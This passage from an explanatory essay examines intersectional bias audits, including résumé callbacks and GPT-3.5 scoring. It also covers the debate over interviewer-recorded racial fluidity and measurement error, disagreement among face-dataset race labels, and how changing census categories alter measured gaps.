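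The *subordinate male target hypothesis*, which comes from work on how dominant groups keep their position, predicts the opposite. It holds that these groups direct the harshest discrimination at the men of other groups, whom they see as rivals or threats. Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach propose a third theory, *intersectional invisibility*. They argue that people tend to picture a Black person as a man and a woman as white, and so overlook Black women. This can spare Black women some active hostility, but it also makes others less likely to notice, remember or represent them.

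Knowing which group comes last isn't enough to choose between these theories. Black men received the fewest callbacks in Boston and Chicago, but the race gap was about the same for men (3.0 points) as for women (3.3). They came last because employers slightly preferred women of both races. The male target hypothesis predicts a larger race gap among men, which An and colleagues found. But neither it nor double jeopardy explains why Black women scored higher than white women.

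Invisibility is harder to test with résumés, because the experimenter makes sure that a person or a program reads every application. The idea would apply better to who hears about a job or whom colleagues remember to recommend. The General Motors case, in which the judge took the hiring of white women as proof that women had not suffered discrimination, illustrates invisibility better than any callback rate.

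Considering a third attribute can also change which group appears worst off. In the science tests that Van Dusen and colleagues analysed, Black and Hispanic women and Black men whose parents hadn't been to college had the largest shortfalls. Neither the theory that minority men are worst off nor the theory that minority women are can account for both results.

All three theories are about human motives and habits of thought. A language model might pick up similar patterns from what people write, but VoxDev's article also suggests that developers may have overcorrected for some biases while introducing others. The reversal between 2023 and 2024 fits that explanation, though none of these audits tests it.

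### Errors of size and errors of order

The additive model does well on some outcomes and badly on others:

| Outcome | How well addition does | Who fares worst |
|---|---|---|
| Health, in surveys with many strata | Close for most strata, uncertain for small ones | Depends on the outcome |
| Callbacks in Boston and Chicago | Very close, with a wide margin of error | Black men |
| US median incomes in 1984 | Right order, but much too low for Black women | Black women |
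| GPT-3.5's résumé scores | Wrong order | Black men |

In Gender Shades, too, addition mainly gets the size wrong.

A company that misjudges the size of a disadvantage may spend too much or too little on a remedy, but one that misjudges which groups are worse off can help the wrong people. Suppose an employer used GPT-3.5 to score applicants and tried to correct the two average gaps that An and colleagues found. It would add 0.07 points to every Black candidate's score and subtract 0.45 from every woman's. This would close the average gaps for race and gender, but Black men would still score below white men, by 0.23 points. So would white women, who scored above white men before the correction.

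## Whether a person's category is stable enough to be a variable

The calculations so far use the race and gender columns without questioning the entries. If two people would fill them in differently for the same applicant, or one person would fill them in differently next year, it's less clear what a gap between groups measures. A long-running US survey and several collections of labelled photographs show how often such classifications differ or change.

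### Seventeen entries for one person

*Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) uses a survey of 12,686 Americans who were 14 to 22 in 1979. Interviewers questioned them every year until 1994 and every other year after that. In all but one of the surveys up to 1998, the interviewer finished by recording the person's race as "white", "black" or "other". Nobody told the interviewers how to decide, and by that point in the interview they had heard about the person's job, income and family. Some people therefore have 17 entries, and the table shows how each entry compares with the one before.

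| Previous entry | White next time | Black next time | Other next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Black | 1.3% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| Other | 45.1% | 2.3% | 52.6% |

The interviewers' entry for race changed about 6% of the time, and 20% of the sample had at least one change. Their entry for gender changed only 0.27% of the time, so Saperstein and Penner doubt that careless recording explains the changes in race. But most of the changes in race were between "white" and "other". Only about one in nine, or 0.7% of all pairs of consecutive entries, was directly between "white" and "Black".

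Interviewers' entries tended to change with people's circumstances. Among people with the same previous entry, the odds of being recorded as black were 41% higher for those who had been in jail or prison and 39% higher for those who had been unemployed for more than four months in a year. The differences are smaller than these odds suggest. Among people previously recorded as white, the next interviewer also recorded as white 96% of those who had stayed in work and 95% of those who had just had their first long spell of unemployment.

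Several setbacks together matter more than one. In Saperstein and Penner's model, a 29-year-old married father whose race was last recorded as "white" has a 96% chance of being recorded as white the next time. The chance is 85% for an otherwise similar man who is unmarried and poor and has been in prison and out of work. Saperstein and Penner argue that changes in individuals' race help to preserve the inequality between races if people who do well become white and people who do badly become Black.

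These results count against treating race as fixed, but it could still be a property of a person, since such properties can change, as weight does. The relational view gets more support from the claim that a person's race depends on what observers know about her position in society, but critics have disputed that claim.

### Prison for men, welfare for women

In a follow-up, *Engendering Racial Perceptions* (Penner and Saperstein, 2013), the same two sociologists looked at men and women separately. According to the sociology website The Society Pages, recorded race changed about equally often for men and women, but for partly different reasons. Interviewers were less likely to classify women who had received welfare as white and more likely to classify them as black, while welfare made no such difference for men. Prison affected how interviewers classified men but not women. Poverty lowered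 the chance of being classified as white for both, but more for men. Living in the suburbs or the inner city had similar effects on both.

If this is right, analysts can't assume that the race column is independent of the gender column. Suppose that learning an applicant has been on welfare makes a loan officer more likely to see the applicant as Black if she is a woman, but not if he is a man. An analyst who later uses both columns to explain the officer's decisions would treat race and gender as separate inputs, even though the applicant's gender affected how the officer perceived their race.

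This is evidence that racial classification depends on gender, which is a weaker claim than that the two are inseparable. We can write the officer's judgement as a function of appearance, welfare, prison and gender, with gender as a separate input that interacts with welfare. The dependence also seems to run mainly one way. Mutual constitution would require gender to depend on race as well, but interviewers almost never changed their minds about anyone's gender.

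### Could random mistakes produce the pattern?

Kramer, DeFina and Hannon replied in 2016 that random mistakes could create the link between status and race by themselves. The best explanation of how comes from Gullickson, in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*. (Gullickson is a friend of both Saperstein and Penner, and has written a paper with Saperstein.)

He invented 10,000 people who never change race. Nine in ten belong to an advantaged group with 10% unemployment, and the rest belong to a disadvantaged group with 20%. He then gave a random 1% of them the wrong group label in each of two surveys. People whose label changes by mistake come from the whole population, so about 11% of them are unemployed. That rate is slightly higher than for people who keep the "advantaged" label and far lower than for people who keep the "disadvantaged" one. In a standard regression,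 unemployment therefore appears to raise the odds of a "disadvantaged" label by about half, even though it has no effect on how anyone is labeled.

Kramer and his colleagues had run a similar test on the survey itself, using what people called themselves in 1979 and 2002. They made the two answers identical, altered 1.6% of the 1979 answers at random, and found links as strong as the published ones. Saperstein and Penner (2016), in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, objected that mistakes would affect both years. When they spread the same number of mistakes across both, the false link between unemployment and calling oneself Black was only half as strong as the real one and matched it in 2% of runs.

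That is a good answer for self-description, but not for the interviewers' entries. Here are Saperstein and Penner's own results for the entry "black", in log-odds:

| Experience | Link in the real data | Average link from random mistakes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Long unemployment | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Poverty | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Prison | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Welfare | 0.18 | 0.11 |

For the entry "white", the real links were only slightly stronger than the simulated ones, so this kind of model can't show whether the real links are due to mistakes.

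A better test compares each person's entries before and after a setback, and this removed the false link in Gullickson's simulation. When Saperstein and Penner ran this test, most of the links between setbacks and interviewers' entries shrank to almost nothing. In their simpler model, interviewers were 4.3 percentage points less likely to enter "white" for people who had been in prison. In the within-person comparison, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be chance. The effect of prison on calling oneself white shrank less, from 8.7 points to 4.7, but this result relies on two answers given 23 years apart to differently worded questions.

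*Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* (Hannon and DeFina, 2016) looked at the 620 people in the survey who were interviewed at least once while in jail or prison. For 61 of them, "white" made up a smaller share of the entries from prison than of the earlier ones, while for another 61 the share was larger by almost exactly the same amount.

Saperstein and Penner consider an experiment their strongest causal evidence. They and three colleagues showed people the same faces above either a business suit or a janitor's overalls, and the clothes affected which race people chose. Even when people chose "white" for a face above overalls, they moved the computer mouse closer to the "black" box on the way. So signs of status can influence how people see race. The survey gives much weaker evidence that prison or unemployment does so in everyday life. The same doubt applies to the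 differences between men and women, which also rest on interviewers' entries. Random mistakes might produce some of these differences, because the false link they create is strongest where the racial gap in imprisonment or unemployment is largest, and that gap can differ by gender.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Among people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, 87% had their recorded race change at least once, compared with 8% of everyone else. Kramer and his colleagues blame the flawed set of options, because interviewers had no "Hispanic" box and often alternated between "white" and "other". Gullickson replies that an interviewer makes a mistake only if she records something other than what she meant to. By that definition, if she records a Hispanic man as "white" when he has a job and "other" when he loses it, both entries accurately report how she saw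 him.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender, which approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black ones. A clerk records a random 10% of each group as belonging to the other. The "white" column then contains 900 white applicants, of whom 720 got loans, and 100 Black applicants, of whom 60 did, so its approval rate is 78%. The rate in the "Black" column is (540 + 80) / 1,000 = 62%. The measured gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to 16.

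In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of "white" entries that are right + share of "Black" entries that are right − 1)

which gives 20 × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 16. An auditor who knows how often the clerk errs can recover the true gap by dividing 16 by 0.8. The damage is much worse when one group is small. With 1,900 white and 100 Black applicants, the same clerk puts 190 white people in the "Black" column alongside only 90 Black ones, and the measured gap is about 6 points.

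Mistakes that aren't random can make a gap look larger. Suppose the groups are equal again, and the 100 white applicants whom the clerk enters as Black were all refused, while the 100 Black applicants he enters as white were all approved. The measured rates are now 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points. Dividing by 0.8 would increase the error by raising the gap to 50 points. This is an extreme version of what Saperstein and Penner describe, in which people who do well become white and people who do badly become Black.

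In real data, classification errors often correlate with social status. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that errors in the usual way of estimating race from surnames and addresses correlate strongly with demographic and socioeconomic factors. The lending audit by Coots and colleagues relied on such estimates.

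Wrong race labels also distort the interaction between race and gender. At the lender from earlier sections, with four equal groups, mislabeling the race of one person in ten at random would shrink the interaction from −15 points to −12. If the clerk made these mistakes only about women, the data could show an interaction that doesn't exist. A true race gap of 15 points for both genders would appear as 15 points among men and 12 among women.

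### Whether face datasets agree

People who label photographs by race usually have little information besides the face. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) examined four datasets that researchers use to test face recognition for bias, all with the categories Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset to learn how its labellers sorted faces, then tested it on the other three. Each classifier was less accurate, on average, on the other three datasets than on its own. The largest drop was from 90% to 72%, and the smallest from 81% to 76.5%.

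The four classifiers agreed most about faces labelled "Black" and least about those labelled "white". Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrow, stereotyped selection of Black faces. To investigate, they collected 27 to 49 photographs of people from each of eight ethnic groups, with two groups from each region. The table shows how far the classifiers agreed, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

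| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

An audit's single error rate for "Black faces" may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate for Ethiopians. Where the datasets included several photographs of the same person, the disagreements were concentrated on particular people, which random mistakes wouldn't produce.

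Khan and Fu have weaker evidence for their further conclusion that each dataset has a substantially different system of racial categories. They split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. On average, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another only 3% to 9% more than classifiers from different datasets did. Training on a third of the data probably made them less consistent, but much of the disagreement evidently arises within a single dataset.

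More recently, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million images of people in a collection that developers use to train image models. To check their classifier, they had two people label 648 of the images by perceived race, in seven categories. On the same kind of scale, the two people's agreement was 0.65 with each other and averaged 0.64 with the classifier. The classifier was about as good as a second person, and neither was very reliable. Disagreement was high among white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and between East and Southeast Asian ones. For gender, the classifier and the labellers never confused male with female, though they sometimes disagreed about whether they could tell.

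Some researchers get higher accuracy by using fewer categories. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that three programs correctly identified the race of computer-generated faces 88% to 96% of the time. The test used four categories and left out Middle Eastern and Latino, which earlier studies had found hard to distinguish. The "correct" race was also just the one named in the prompt, so the high accuracy may only reflect stereotypes common to the programs and the image generator. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) kept those two categories, and its human raters were less accurate on Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces.

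Replacing race with skin tone, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in Gender Shades, does not fully solve the problem. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) finds that people's ratings of skin tone depend on both their own race and the race of the person they are rating. Together, the two biases came to about two and a half steps on a ten-step scale. Measuring the skin with an instrument would avoid these biases, but the person has to be present.

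### A new question on the form

Governments also change the categories. As Saperstein and Penner note, US census-takers could have recorded the same person as "Hindu" in 1920, "White" in 1940, "Other" in 1960 and "Asian" in 1980.

The latest change came in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget revised the standard that federal agencies follow. Agencies had usually asked one question about Hispanic origin and another about race. The new standard combines them into one question that allows several answers, with "Hispanic or Latino" listed alongside "White" and "Black or African American". It also adds "Middle Eastern or North African", a group that agencies previously counted as white.

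A gap between groups can therefore change even when nobody's treatment has changed. Suppose a lender approves 80% of 900 applicants of European descent, 60% of 100 applicants of Middle Eastern descent, and 65% of Black applicants. Under the old categories, which count the first two groups as white, the white approval rate is 78% and the gap between white and Black applicants is 13 points. Under the new categories, which count Middle Eastern applicants separately, the white approval rate is 80% and the gap is 15 points. An analyst could easily mistake this increase for growing discrimination.

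The effect of the combined question is harder to predict, because a woman who used to answer "Hispanic" to one question and "white" to the other may now choose both or only "Hispanic", and the old records don't show which. Something similar happened in Saperstein and Penner's survey, where people chose from 28 origins in 1979 but answered separate questions about Hispanic origin and race in 2002. Of those who had given an origin that was neither Black nor European, 57% called themselves white in 2002. The usual solution is to ask some people both versions in the same year and use their answers to translate between the two.

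Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the new standard. In September 2025 the Office extended the deadline by six months, and that December its chief statistician said the Trump administration was considering a reversal. Anyone who combines federal records from 2026 therefore needs to check which question each agency asked.

### A scanner with two settings

Some people fit none of the available categories. For example, airport scanners flag the nonbinary writer Sasha Costanza-Chock. The officer presses a "male" or "female" button to set the body shape that the software treats as normal, and the software marks any differences for a search by hand. Costanza-Chock has described how the scanner flags the groin on the "female" setting and would flag the chest on the "male" setting.

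A log of these settings would have no missing values. Even if every officer pressed the same button for Costanza-Chock, the setting still wouldn't fit. A third button for nonbinary travellers wouldn't solve the problem, because their bodies differ from one another. The software uses a single setting for both the chest and the groin, which works only if the two go together.

In 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration announced new scanner software that doesn't need the gender setting. That is a better solution than recording gender more accurately, because the scanner is supposed to find weapons, not classify people. But to check whether the new software still flags transgender and nonbinary travellers more often, an auditor would have to ask travellers about their gender.

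### Three readings of a changed entry

When two records disagree about a person's race, there are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest reading is *error in a stable fact*. The person's race hasn't changed, and somebody ticked the wrong box. The remedy is to record race more carefully, compare a sample of the records with a better source, and correct the gap for the error rate, as in the calculation that turned 16 points back into 20. This reading fits some of the survey's changes, since a third of the people whose entry ever changed had just one entry that differed from the rest.

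The records may instead contain *several facts under one name*. What a woman calls herself and what a loan officer takes her to be are different dimensions of race, and both entries can be right. The scanner's gender setting has a similar fault. The remedy is to give each fact its own column, record who supplied it and when, and use the column that suits the question. Changing the officer's entry to match the woman's would erase the fact that matters most in judging whether he discriminated. This reading fits much of the disagreement about Hispanic people in the survey, and probably some of the disagreement over faces.

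On the most radical reading, race is *a status created by the act of classifying*. A jury's verdict makes a defendant a convicted person rather than recording that he already was one. Similarly, a driver may count as Hispanic during a police stop because the officer takes him to be Hispanic. Saperstein and Penner are close to this view when they deny that anyone is white or Black "as an inherent part of their being". Official declarations can work this way too. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian collection of politicians' faces, uses the race each politician declared when registering, and warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence these declarations.

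If classification creates the status, there is no true value to correct towards. The remedy is to record each classification as an event, with one row per encounter instead of one per person, and to examine the classifier's decisions as closely as any others. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) does this with police records of drivers who were stopped more than once and whose race officers perceived differently between stops. Officers were more likely to search or arrest the same driver when they perceived him as Hispanic than when they perceived him as white. Comparing stops of the same driver controls for whatever doesn't change about him, but not for the neighbourhood, the time of day or his behaviour, any of which could have affected both how the officer saw him and what the officer did.

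A lender could run the same test on repeat applicants whom two loan officers classified differently. It would need a great many repeat applicants, since the officers would agree about most of them.
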